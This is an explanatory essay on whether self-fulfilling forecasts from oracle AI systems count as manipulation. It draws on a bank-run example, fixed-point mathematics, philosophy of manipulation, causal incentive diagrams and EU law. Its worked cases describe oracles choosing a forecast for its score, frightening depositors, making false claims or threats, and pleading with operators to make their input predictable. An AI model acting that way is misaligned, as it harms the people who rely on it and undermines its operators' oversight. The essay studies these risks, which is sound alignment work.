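# Do self-fulfilling predictions from oracle AI systems count as manipulation?

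## What is an oracle AI, and how can a prediction make itself true?

An oracle AI is an AI system that can act on the world only by answering questions. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend, have discussed oracles for well over a decade as a comparatively safe way to use very capable AI. But people act on the answers they get, and sometimes acting on a prediction makes it come true. Some alignment writers call it manipulation when an oracle makes such a prediction. Others regard it as different from, and milder than, the persuasion and deception that people fear from powerful AI.

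Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out the proposal to build oracles in *Thinking inside the box* (2012), in response to a worry about AI in general. They saw no strong reason to think that machine intelligence would stop at the human level, and a system well past that level would have great power to steer the future towards its own goals, which might be flawed. Solving that problem in general had turned out harder than expected, so they examined the narrower approach of limiting what the machine can do. An oracle with bad goals cannot carry out a plan by itself, because somebody has to read the answer, believe it and act, and that person can always decline. Even so, they found considerable difficulties in controlling an oracle. More recently, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a machine that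 only predicts and never develops preferences, whereas older work on oracles mostly tried to contain a finished superintelligence.

Any such design leaves one channel open, namely the answer, and the channel runs through the people who read it.

### Merton's bank run

Sociologists described self-fulfilling predictions long before oracle AI became a concern. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, illustrates them with an invented bank, the Last National, in 1932. The bank is flourishing, and a large part of its assets is liquid, but a false rumour spreads that it is insolvent. The bank's stability depends on depositors trusting it to keep its promises, so the rumour will come true if enough of them believe it. One Wednesday, days before payday, an unusual number of factory workers queue at the tellers' windows. The queue alarms other depositors, who join it, and by the end of Thursday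 the bank has failed. By contrast, Merton notes, predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit.

Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that begins as "a false definition of the situation" and prompts new behaviour that makes the false idea come true. The initial falsehood matters to him. The Last National Bank was solvent and would have lasted for years without the rumour, but whoever started the rumour could afterwards cite the bank's closure as proof that they had been right. Karl Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", after the prophecy that Oedipus fulfils by trying to escape it.

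The requirement that the belief be false is awkward to apply when there was no settled fact for the belief to get wrong. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, gives the example of police who attack an unruly crowd because they believe it is violent, and the crowd then fights back. There may be no good answer to whether the crowd was peaceable before the attack. Biggs therefore asks whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome. If the crowd would have gone home had the police held back, the police's belief was at least arbitrary, which is enough for him. He also requires that at least some of the people involved mistake the order of cause and effect. In a bank run, for example, depositors think they are fleeing a failing bank and do not see that their flight makes it fail. Biggs does not count the British habit of driving on the left, because every driver knows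 that each of them keeps left because the others do.

Writers on oracle AI have dropped both conditions. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a prediction self-fulfilling if it equals what the forecaster believes about the event, given that the forecaster has made that prediction. Under this definition, nobody needs to have been wrong. If an oracle foresees that its forecast will set off a bank run, and includes the run in the probability of failure it reports, it is reporting what it believes. A depositor who understands this can believe the forecast too, and may still sensibly join the queue. Unlike the rumour about the Last National, which was false before it came true, the oracle's forecast is accurate from the moment anybody reads it. This matters to whether the forecast counts as manipulation,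 since the most familiar way of manipulating people is to tell them something false.

### Predictions that stay correct after publication

Let p be the probability that an oracle announces for an event, and let f(p) be the event's actual probability after readers have seen p and reacted to it. The function f describes the readers and their circumstances more than it describes the oracle. If f(p) changes with p, the prediction is performative, meaning that announcing it changes the probability of the event. A performative prediction is self-fulfilling if f(p) = p. Mathematicians call such a value of p a fixed point of f.

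The word "performative" entered machine learning through a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo and colleagues. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction* that the field had until then assumed that a model's predictions don't affect its data, an assumption that fails once the model is used among people. If a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a clip, it shows the clip prominently and the visitor is more likely to watch. If a traffic service predicts an empty road, drivers switch to it and fill it. Perdomo and colleagues allowed the data to depend on the model. Their counterpart to the fixed point is a "performatively stable" model, one that still fits best when tested on the data that its own use has produced. The influence in these cases comes from many small predictions about individuals. An oracle whose one forecast reaches everybody at once is closer to the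 older case of the economist who publishes an outlook for the whole economy.

Economists had worried about that case since the 1920s. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible in principle, because any forecast published with authority would change what businesses and consumers did and so make itself wrong. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied in 1954 with a paper on prices, and Herbert Simon replied the same year with one on how election forecasts affect voters. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which the forecaster does not publish, from public ones, which can alter events. They asked when a public prediction can alter events and still come true.

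Their answer was that f only has to be continuous, meaning that a small change in the announced probability never makes the resulting probability jump. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show why by drawing f in a square, with the announced probability along the bottom edge and the resulting probability up the side, both running from 0 to 1. The two probabilities are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The curve of f starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it. Because the curve has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and wherever it does, the published forecast is correct. When an event has more than two possible outcomes, a theorem of the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer shows that a correct forecast still exists.

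The argument depends on continuity. Suppose a regulator rescues a bank whenever an oracle puts its chance of survival below 60%, and otherwise stays out. The bank survives with probability 95% if the regulator steps in and 40% if not. Then every announcement below 60% leads to 95%, every announcement of 60% or more leads to 40%, and no figure the oracle announces can be accurate. The same problem can arise in more realistic settings. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modeled a whole exchange economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in a well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. Grunberg himself later stated the result cautiously, writing in *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986) that in most cases of self-defeating public predictions at least one correct prediction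 exists "conceptually".

Palacio-Vera (2023) observes in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that to find that prediction, the forecaster in the 1954 argument has to know the whole of f, including how far people will believe the forecast, and may never be able to learn it. This made the theorem mostly theoretical for the economists of the 1950s, but it would be more practical for an AI system that modelled its readers very well. Oesterheld and colleagues assume in their setting that the forecaster knows f and the person asking does not.

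### One bank, two accurate answers

The pencil may cross the diagonal more than once. Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with a newspaper whose AI announces the probability p of a run on a certain bank, which readers take into account when they decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run is then

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The second term is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so the newspaper can publish any of these figures and be right. If it starts near 10% or 90% and keeps correcting its forecast, the forecast approaches that figure, but if it starts near 60%, the forecast moves away. For example, if the newspaper prints 50%, the formula gives a real probability of 47.6%. If it then prints a correction to 47.6%, the probability drops again, and further corrections lead down towards 10%. If it starts at 70%, the formula gives 71.8%, and further corrections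 lead up towards 90%.

Bank runs are prone to this pattern because depositors imitate one another. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite, and treats bank runs as made up entirely of trackers and traffic jams as made up of hermits. Trackers amplify a forecast. If readers instead dampen forecasts, so that moving the announcement by ten points always moves the outcome by clearly less than ten, f has exactly one fixed point. How often an oracle faces several self-fulfilling answers therefore depends on how strongly its readers react, which nobody can settle by mathematics alone.

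The whole problem arises even in a simpler version of the bank example, where someone asks an oracle how likely a bank is to survive the year and the bank's depositors read the answer. If the oracle announces 97%, the depositors leave their money where it is, and the bank survives with probability 97%; the other 3% covers the ordinary ways in which a trusted bank can fail. If the oracle announces 2%, the depositors run, and the bank survives with probability 2%. So f(0.97) = 0.97 and f(0.02) = 0.02, and both answers are accurate once announced. Among a thousand such banks whose fates do not affect one another, about 970 would survive if an oracle announced 97% for each, and about 20 would survive if it announced 2% for each. The oracle would be perfectly calibrated in both cases, though a scoring rule might still rank one set of predictions above the other.

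Requiring accuracy rules out many forecasts. If the oracle announced 50%, frightened depositors would presumably withdraw enough to push the real figure well below that, and the forecast would be wrong. But requiring accuracy gives no reason to prefer the forecast that leaves the bank standing. Depositors also can't tell from what they observe that a very different forecast would have been just as accurate, because they see only one number and it turns out to be correct.

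A prediction can be a fixed point without causing anything. If an oracle gives a probability of almost 100% to the sun rising tomorrow, the forecast is still correct after the announcement. It therefore satisfies f(p) = p and counts as self-fulfilling on the definition that Oesterheld and colleagues use. In ordinary speech it is not self-fulfilling, since the sun would have risen whatever the oracle announced. Here f is flat because every p leads to the same outcome, and only one p matches that outcome. Biggs asks whether a different belief would have produced a different result, and this test distinguishes the bank example from the sunrise. It is clearer to keep "self-fulfilling" for predictions that also pass this test, meaning performative predictions that are correct once announced.

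Some cases lie in between. Suppose that the depositors hardly react, so that the bank's chance of survival is 90% if the oracle announces 0%, rises evenly with the announcement, and reaches 95% if the oracle announces 100%. Then f(p) = 0.90 + 0.05p, and the only accurate answer is about 94.7%. The forecast slightly influences events, but an oracle that must be accurate has no choice about what to announce. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) argues that what matters is whether the oracle has such a choice, not whether it influences events. People consult an oracle to be informed and therefore influenced, he argues, so influence is its purpose rather than a defect. His example is a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, when her investors will also read the answer. Announcing 0.1 makes 0.1 come true, announcing 0.9 makes 0.9 come true,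 and 0.8 also works, but precariously. Whichever figure the oracle reports, it decides something about her company on grounds that her question didn't supply. Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to use that discretion.

Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017) wrote in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* that most oracles would have a motive to manipulate the people who consult them, wording their answers so as to gain power over events. This claim has two parts, that such answers are manipulative and that oracles will tend to give them, and a reader can accept either without the other. For the oracle that announces 2%, the first question is whether it manipulates the depositors, given that the figure is accurate and that they run for reasons they would themselves accept. This depends on what manipulation is, and perhaps on whether the answer was chosen for its effects, meaning that the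 system or its training picked it because of what it makes readers do. The second question is whether an oracle would come to announce 2% when 97% was just as accurate, which depends on how people score it, train it and search among its possible answers.

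## What makes an influence manipulative?

Philosophers usually place manipulation somewhere between rational persuasion, which gives a person reasons, and coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. They disagree about what else makes an influence manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised March 2026) opens with Irving, who has failed to persuade Tonya by argument to do what he wants and will not use force. He could nag her, make her feel guilty, exaggerate the advantages of his plan, threaten to sulk, or make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. People could reasonably call any of these manipulative, but they work in quite different ways. Tonya will almost certainly notice the nagging, but Irving can undermine her confidence in her judgement only if she does not notice what he is doing.

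### Getting round a person's reason

Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason fits the contrast between manipulation and giving reasons, but it covers very few cases. The clearest is subliminal advertising as people popularly imagine it, in which a message too brief to notice urges viewers to drink Coke, and they buy one without ever having considered it. That would plainly be manipulation, though real subliminal advertising probably has no such power. The definition excludes almost every other case, including Irving making Tonya feel guilty, because she goes on deliberating and the guilt becomes part of what she deliberates about.

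A looser definition counts any influence that works by something other than reasons as manipulative. This covers guilt trips, but also gruesome pictures on cigarette packets, which may give smokers no new information, and dressing up for a date. People dress up to make an impression, even though one evening's clothes are poor evidence of what they are like from day to day. It seems odd to call that manipulation, at least if the word is meant as a criticism.

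Massimo Renzo holds instead that manipulators deliberately exploit a person's ability to respond to reasons so that the person responds badly, either by doing the wrong thing or by doing the right thing for the wrong reason. On this view, someone can be manipulated even if she deliberates carefully throughout. It remains unclear which reasons count, because someone can respond well to her reasons as she sees them and still miss what would be best for her.

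Even accurate information can raise the question of manipulation. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if the surgeon says that 90% of patients survive it than if she says that 10% die. The two statements are equivalent, and she has to put one of them first. Some defenders of "nudges", subtle influences that steer people towards better choices, conclude that she does nothing manipulative by picking the more effective wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of Jones, who is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that passengers can't avoid bumping into one another. Jones deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable does not excuse him. The analogy shows that the surgeon can't be defended merely on the grounds that she had to put one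 statement first. It does not prove that she manipulates anyone, because what Jones does is wrong whether or not it counts as manipulation.

### Trickery and pressure

Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that manipulating someone means trying to make theirs fall short of those ideals. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what is relevant to the choice. In the standard example, Shakespeare's Iago makes Othello believe falsely that his wife is unfaithful and feel a jealousy that nothing she has done warrants. On this view, deception is one of several kinds of manipulation. A guilt trip is another, because it makes someone feel guiltier than they should.

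Writers in this tradition disagree about whether a state of mind has to be faulty in fact or faulty in the influencer's view. Suppose Iago had sincerely believed his own story. Othello's belief would still have been false, but Iago would not have been trying to give him a belief that Iago regarded as false. On Noggle's version, Iago would not be manipulating Othello, but he might be if the belief only has to be faulty in fact.

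Nagging is the usual counterexample. A teenager who nags her parents for a new phone makes refusal unpleasant, but she need not give them any false belief or misplaced emotion, and they know what she wants. In 1986, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described this sort of manipulation with the example of a doctor who lets a patient know that he will be upset if she does not take a drug. She remains unconvinced that she needs it, but takes it to stay on good terms with him. The doctor does not coerce her, because refusing would be awkward but far from impossible. Pressure explains why the doctor and the teenager are manipulative, but not why Iago is, since he never makes it unpleasant for Othello to disagree. Most philosophers who write about pressure therefore treat it as one form of manipulation among others.

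Joel Rudinow had already combined the two ideas in 1978, defining manipulation as deceiving people or playing on a supposed weakness of theirs. This covers most of Irving's tactics but doesn't explain why one word applies to such different things. Noggle argued in 2025 that tricksters and naggers both induce mistakes, tricksters by getting people to adopt a faulty state of mind and naggers by getting them to act against their better judgement. Pressure probably doesn't always work like this, since a parent might reasonably decide that a quiet week is worth the price of a phone. Shlomo Cohen, also in 2025, gives up on a strict definition and treats manipulation as a matter of degree. He lists features that make an influence more or less like the clearest cases, including whether it exploits psychological vulnerabilities and whether it is transparent.

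Some people also seem to be victims of manipulation without being tricked or nagged. In another of Rudinow's examples, a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward fools a police officer into thinking he is suicidal, and the officer takes him to the hospital and asks for his admission. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but the hospital's rules oblige her to admit him at the officer's request. She understands her situation correctly, but the man has arranged it so that she must do what he wants. Claudia Mills prefers to reserve the word "manipulation" for tampering with what goes on in a person's mind, which would cover the officer and leave out the psychiatrist. The political scientist William Riker, by contrast, included tactics such as gerrymandering in a book on political manipulation and described them as "structuring the world so you can win".

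### Hidden influence and indifference to reasons

Much of the writing on digital technology defines manipulation by its concealment. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define it as hidden influence, which people are unaware of and could not easily detect. In a companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), they add that online manipulators target and exploit weaknesses in how people make decisions. Their definition fits gaslighting, in which one person makes another doubt her own understanding of events, because a victim who recognised the tactic would have a good reason to stop doubting herself. It also explains why manipulation threatens autonomy, since people cannot scrutinise or resist an influence they do not know about.

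Peer pressure is harder to reconcile with the view that manipulation must be hidden. When teenagers press a friend to smoke, the friend knows what they are doing and what they want. Radim Belohrad suggests that manipulators must hide their real intention. This fits Iago, who poses as Othello's friend, but not the teenagers, who don't hide their intention.

Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, takes such cases to show that manipulation is only sometimes hidden, and proposes that it is always careless. On his account, a manipulator wants someone to think, feel or do something, and chooses a method without caring whether it shows that person good reasons to do so. In a later post, *Rethinking Manipulation*, he calls this attitude "indifference", because "careless" suggested laziness and manipulators often plan meticulously. One of his examples is sharing fake news to show that one belongs to a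 group. Unlike a liar, the sharer need not want anyone to believe a falsehood, but the sharer also doesn't choose the story because it is informative. The account fits nagging well, and also Iago, who cares only about how the handkerchief he plants will affect Othello. Dressing up for a date is still a hard case, since people choose the clothes for the impression they make and seldom ask whether that impression is a good reason for anything. A defender of Klenk would have to accept that this is mildly manipulative or explain why it isn't.

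### Does manipulation need an intention?

Most of these definitions assume that the manipulator is trying to do something. Noggle's 1996 account refers to an attempt, Renzo's refers to deliberate exploitation, and Susser and colleagues require the hidden influence to be intentional. Klenk requires the manipulator to have an aim, but not an intention to mislead or to undermine anyone's reasoning.

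Everyday cases suggest that manipulation doesn't require a conscious intention. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who she thinks give her too little attention. The presents make them feel guilty, and Joan plausibly manipulates them without ever consciously meaning to. Small children also seem able to manipulate their parents before they can form complicated plans about other people's minds. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to want someone to do something and to be reckless about how one gets them to do it, and that manipulators need not know they have this aim.

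Machines make it harder to say whether manipulation requires intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries out different content and notifications on a platform's users and keeps whatever raises some target, such as purchases. It might well select something that we would call manipulative if a human designer had chosen it. One could respond that manipulation does not require intention, or that the algorithm does not manipulate because it has none. Jessica Pepp and colleagues, who write about "manipulative machines", take a middle position and say that technologies can manipulate in a looser sense, while Sven Nyholm calls such influences "manipulation-like". Klenk's account applies to the algorithm fairly directly, because it does not select content for whether it gives users good reasons. One can also attribute the manipulation to designers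 who did not take enough care.

These writers may use different names for what happened, but they can all agree that the algorithm kept a certain notification because of its effect on users. Nothing in the algorithm had to represent that effect or plan for it, and nobody had to intend it.

### Definitions made for AI

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) examine how systems might come to manipulate people when no designer wants them to. They describe four features that a definition of manipulation could use (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and explain what is difficult about each, but do not propose a single definition.

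A system has an incentive to influence people in a particular way if doing so would raise its reward during training. For example, a recommender that is rewarded for watch time has an incentive to show viewers a long series of videos that they keep watching only because they have already watched so much. But training may never find the rewarded behaviour, and a system with random settings could, with very low probability, manipulate people by accident.

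For this reason, Carroll and colleagues consider intent separately. They say a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour will affect some objective. This definition makes no claim about consciousness. One test they discuss, from Hal Ashton, is whether the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause that result, and benefited from it. It is hard to check what a system foresees, because researchers can't simply read a language model's picture of the world. They can instead change how the system's actions affect people and see whether it adjusts to keep its influence.

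Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. If they are aware of the influence and agree to it, Carroll and colleagues would call it persuasion, and if they are aware but do not agree, coercion. It is unclear how much users have to know to count as aware. They might know that they are using a recommender but not how its makers trained it. Influence can also be covert when everything said is true. For example, someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can tell them about real recent crashes.

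Recent work has narrowed these options. For example, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on an interface that discloses manipulation to users, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from them. This definition does not require harm.

Leaving harm out of the definition of manipulation has philosophical support. A well-meant nudge can be manipulative even if it benefits the person, and an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is seems justified but still manipulative. Harm is also hard to measure. Under one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it. To apply this to a recommender system, one has to decide what she would have seen instead, which might be a random feed, a competitor's feed,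 or nothing. Treating all intentional influence as manipulation would avoid this problem, but then a program that puts mathematics exercises in an order that helps students learn more would count as manipulative.

### Tracing an incentive through a diagram

Researchers make the idea of an incentive precise with causal influence diagrams. These consist of points joined by arrows, where an arrow means that one thing directly affects another. Some points stand for the system's decisions, some for facts about the world, and some for the reward that training tries to increase. Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use such diagrams to define an "instrumental control incentive". Roughly, a system has this incentive over some variable X if arrows lead from its decision D to X, and on from X to its reward U:

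D → … → X → … → U

A recommender might choose posts for a user on Monday and again on Tuesday. Monday's posts affect both her clicks that day and her interests on Tuesday, which in turn affect Tuesday's clicks. If training rewards the Monday decision for clicks on both days, that decision affects its own reward partly through her interests on Tuesday. The system therefore has an incentive to change her interests, for example by making them narrower and easier to satisfy. This particular incentive disappears if training rewards the Monday decision only for Monday's clicks, because her later interests then have no effect on the reward for that decision.

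The requirement that the path begin at the system's decision corrects an earlier definition. According to *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), a variable met that definition if the system would benefit from being able to set it at will, so the definition included things the system could not influence. For example, a recommender might get more clicks when it rains, but no arrow leads from its posts to the weather. The arrows must also represent real causes. *Agent Incentives* gives pairs of diagrams that predict the same data whatever the system does but imply different incentives, so it may be impossible to tell from data alone which incentives a system has.

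*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward et al., 2024) connects these paths to intention. It proves that a system can intentionally cause an outcome only if the diagram contains a path from the system's decision through that outcome to its reward. If the diagram is right and has no such path, the system cannot be causing the outcome intentionally. But a path does not prove intention, because it shows only that influencing the outcome could increase the system's reward, and the system may never have learned to do it.

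Researchers can also use the diagram to change what training rewards. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes that designers identify a "delicate state", such as a person's beliefs, that the system should have no incentive to control. Designers then compare each possible action with a baseline action and count only the part of its effect on reward that travels along permitted paths. For the recommender, that would mean scoring Tuesday's clicks as though the user's interests had developed as they would have under the baseline feed. The real posts may still change her interests, but training no longer favours posts for doing so. Designers must still judge what kinds of influence are acceptable when they choose the baseline and decide which parts of a person are delicate.

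### The test in EU law

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act prohibits AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to influence people in certain harmful ways. The ban applies only if the techniques are meant to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm to them or to others, or be reasonably likely to.

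The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* cover systems that manipulate people without any human intending it, even though the word "purposefully" in the EU AI Act suggests that someone must. This can happen when human feedback rewards manipulative answers during training, for instance, and the guidelines cite Carroll and colleagues on how systems can learn manipulation from their data. The guidelines exclude "merely incidental" manipulative behaviour if the provider has taken suitable precautions. The Commission's original proposal covered only systems intended to modify behaviour, and the word "effect" was added later, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Manipulation need not be concealed either, since *Recital 29* in the Act's preamble includes techniques that people notice but cannot resist.

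In its guidelines, the European Commission notes that under EU consumer law even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts people's decisions. It also says that to make an informed decision, people need to know the available options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect their own behaviour. But the Commission wants the ban read narrowly, and the guidelines exclude lawful persuasion from it, including emotional appeals that are transparent and accurate. The Commission's announcement, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), describes the guidelines as non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

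### Five tests

Five tests recur in these definitions, and they disagree about oracles:

- Hidden: people do not know how something is influencing them, or what it is steering them towards.
- Bypasses reason: the influence gets round people's reasoning or corrupts it, including by trickery or by pressure that makes them act against their better judgement.
- Chosen for its effects: a person, a system or its training picked the influence because of what it makes people do. This is possible without any plan.
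- Intended: whoever or whatever exerts the influence acts on a plan or aim that includes its effect on people.
- Harmful: the influence leaves those people, or others, worse off than they would have been without it.

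## Does a self-fulfilling prediction meet the tests for manipulation?

An oracle that announces a 2% chance of survival may or may not be manipulating the bank's depositors, depending on how it arrived at that figure. The depositors can't tell this from the figure. In each of the five versions below, the oracle announces about 2%, the depositors run, and the announcement is accurate.

In the first version, the bank has made so many bad loans that it will almost certainly fail. Suppose f(p) = 0.02 + 0.08p. Even if the oracle announced 97% and everybody stayed calm, the bank would have only about a 10% chance of surviving the year, and the only accurate announcement is about 2.2%. This forecast is self-fulfilling, since it lowers the bank's chances and is correct once announced. But the oracle has no choice between accurate forecasts, and depositors who withdraw their money are acting sensibly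 on good information.

The other four versions concern the healthy bank, for which 97% and 2% are both accurate once announced.

In one of them, the oracle's forecast drifts to 2% during training. Its developers use it on many similar banks and adjust it towards the results after each batch. It first announces 50% because it has little experience. Nervous depositors withdraw some of their money and only 30% of the banks survive, so the next forecast is 30%. That frightens more depositors, and the forecasts continue down to 2% without anything in the process comparing 2% with 97%.

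In another, the oracle works out the result of each accurate announcement and picks the one with the better expected score. Its developers might use the Brier score, which penalises a forecast by the square of the difference between the announced probability and the outcome (1 if the bank survives, 0 if it fails). The expected penalty is about 0.029 (0.97 × 0.03) for announcing 97% and about 0.020 (0.02 × 0.98) for announcing 2%. The oracle announces 2% because a bank in a panic is slightly easier to predict than a trusted one.

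Suppose that the depositors trust the oracle less. If it announced only the 2% forecast, some of them would withdraw their money but others would not, the bank would survive with probability 30%, and the forecast would be wrong. The oracle therefore adds a true and vivid account of families who lost their savings when another bank failed, which it picks to alarm people. Everybody withdraws, and the 2% forecast becomes accurate. Here f depends on the wording as well as the number.

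In the last version, the oracle makes its figure come true with a false claim, a threat or a plea. It might falsely tell depositors that the regulator has already decided to close the bank, or threaten to publish the names of those who stay. One thought experiment gives an example of a plea. A system that predicts the next piece of its own input outputs a message claiming that it is trapped in a computer chip and will suffer horribly unless its operators feed it only zeros. If they give in, the rest of its input is very easy to predict. The example leaves open whether a realistic oracle would ever find such a message.

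| How the oracle arrived at 2% | Hidden | Bypasses reason | Chosen for its effects | Intended | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The evidence allows no other answer | No | No | No | No | Slightly, since the bank was failing anyway |
| Training drifted there | Partly | No | No | No | Yes |
| It beat 97% on expected score | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if the oracle itself compares the effects | Yes |
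| Frightening wording made it accurate | Partly | Probably | Yes | Yes, if the oracle plans the wording | Yes |
| A false claim, threat or plea made it accurate | Yes, except for an open threat | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the oracle plans the message | Yes |

Some of these entries are debatable. When training drifts to a forecast of 2%, the depositors probably don't know that the forecast already allows for their own flight, so they misunderstand how it influences them. But nothing is steering them towards a run, so no one has a purpose to hide. The entries under "Intended" follow a test that Carroll and colleagues take from Hal Ashton, by which a system intends a result if it had alternatives, foresaw the result and benefited from it. An oracle that compares the run that would follow 2% with the calm that would follow 97% would meet this test. If training merely made it tend to announce whichever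 figure scores better, the answer would still be chosen for its effects, but the oracle would not intend them.

The frightening wording is the hardest entry to settle. On Noggle's account, a manipulator tries to produce emotions that do not suit the situation. Fear suits the situation of someone whose bank is about to fail, but this bank is about to fail only because its depositors are afraid, so their fear is not warranted until the queue forms. It seems better to judge the wording by the state of the bank when the oracle composed the message, since otherwise any panic that made a bank fail would count as warranted. By that standard, the wording exploits the depositors.

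*What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, a 2012 discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes a more extreme example. A patient asks a very capable AI for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The AI replies that he won't get rid of it and will soon die in terrible pain. He is so horrified that he kills himself, clumsily and painfully, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. One participant objected that the answer was wrong by the AI's own standard, because the AI told him he would not get rid of the disease but counted his death as getting rid of it. Someone replied that the builders might have asked only for an answer that was technically correct and cheap.

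Another participant said that a well-designed tool would choose its answer separately from how it presents that answer, so it would never pick a presentation to make the answer true. This would prevent the frightening wording, but the oracle could still pick 2% over 97% to improve its score, because in that version the number alone causes the run.

### Manipulating people and manipulating the world

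Some alignment writers call an answer manipulative whenever a system picks it partly for its later effects. This includes cases where nobody is persuaded of anything harmful. Suppose researchers ask a system to name a promising material for solar cells, then train it further on journal articles about whatever it names. If articles on pyrite are confusing and articles on hematite are clear, the system might name hematite because the articles it is then trained on will be easier to predict. The answer is manipulative in this sense even if the researchers lose only some time. People who use the word this way accept that many manipulative answers are harmless and that the danger depends partly on how strongly a system selects answers for their effects.

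In a post on how an oracle might behave after training, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein (2023) worry that oracles' answers can "manipulate the world". One of their examples is a highly trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. If it predicts a rise, people buy and prices go up, and the reverse happens if it predicts a fall. Another is a prediction market on whether a particular person will find a romantic partner. A high probability makes the person look desirable and a low one suggests a hidden flaw, so the forecast may affect who gets in touch. They also worry about effects other than self-fulfilling predictions, because an oracle could try to make the world more predictable without ever reaching a fixed point.

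In their phrase, what is manipulated is the world. People also speak of manipulating a lever or an experimental variable, without implying anything about anyone's reasoning. Armstrong and O'Rorke, by contrast, wrote of oracles manipulating the people who consult them, which sounds much more like what Iago does to Othello. An oracle that picks 2% because of the score it will earn clearly manipulates the world in the first sense, but showing that it manipulates the depositors takes a further argument.

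The milder view appears in the same 2012 discussion. One participant wrote that the problem of self-fulfilling prophecies is "much different" from that of an AI that escapes onto the internet and ruthlessly maximises some goal. The participant thought that an oracle could make such prophecies only if it were designed to account for how its outputs affect their own correctness. People in the discussion also doubted that a system that outputs a single number could do much damage, though they were less sure about one that outputs a great many.

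Others go further and say that a forecaster ought to consider its own influence. If an oracle tells someone that he is not going to think about ice cream, he will think about it, and the prediction fails. On this view, the most useful predictions are the ones that tend to stay true after people hear them. It is reasonable to want this from the oracle that assesses the failing bank, since a figure calculated without considering the depositors' reaction would mislead them. The usual reply is that once a system applies its understanding of the world to the effects of its own answers, it is pursuing a goal, however modest. Even the goal "answer my question" could go wrong if a very capable system found that the easiest way to achieve it was to alter the person asking.

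One can object to self-fulfilling predictions without calling them manipulative. Bengio's *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* lists them as a possible "agentic effect" of an AI that is meant only to predict, such as an election forecast that influences the election, and avoids the word "manipulation" for these cases. *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023) argues that people are right to be suspicious of self-fulfilling predictions, even though true predictions are hard to fault, and that automating prediction makes their problems worse.

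Using "manipulative" broadly has a practical advantage, because a process that chooses between two numbers for their effects would also choose between whole paragraphs for their effects if it were free to write them. A single number is fairly safe because it gives the system so little to work with, not because the process is safe. But calling every such answer manipulative makes it easy to assume that the oracle has deceived or pressured somebody, and it does neither when it reports whichever of two accurate figures scores better.

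### Ways for a predictor to go wrong

Disputes of this kind often stall because people have different failures in mind. John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, offered a prize for a clear account of how a certain kind of predictor could go wrong. He called it "dualist" because its model of the world might include a machine just like itself without giving that machine any special status. Abram Demski, whose short story about an imaginary prediction machine had prompted the post, replied that he wasn't sure what "going wrong" meant and listed several possibilities:

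- The predictor stops being myopic and uses strategies that lower its errors over the long run instead of on each question. It might do this without planning to.
- It makes self-fulfilling prophecies strategically, to lower its error on individual questions. It might still be myopic.
- It has any tendency to make self-fulfilling prophecies, strategic or not.
- It tends to make self-fulfilling prophecies that differ from the ones society has already settled on.
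- It strategically lowers its errors by some means other than giving what people would intuitively call better answers.
- It strategically manipulates the world in any way, towards any end.
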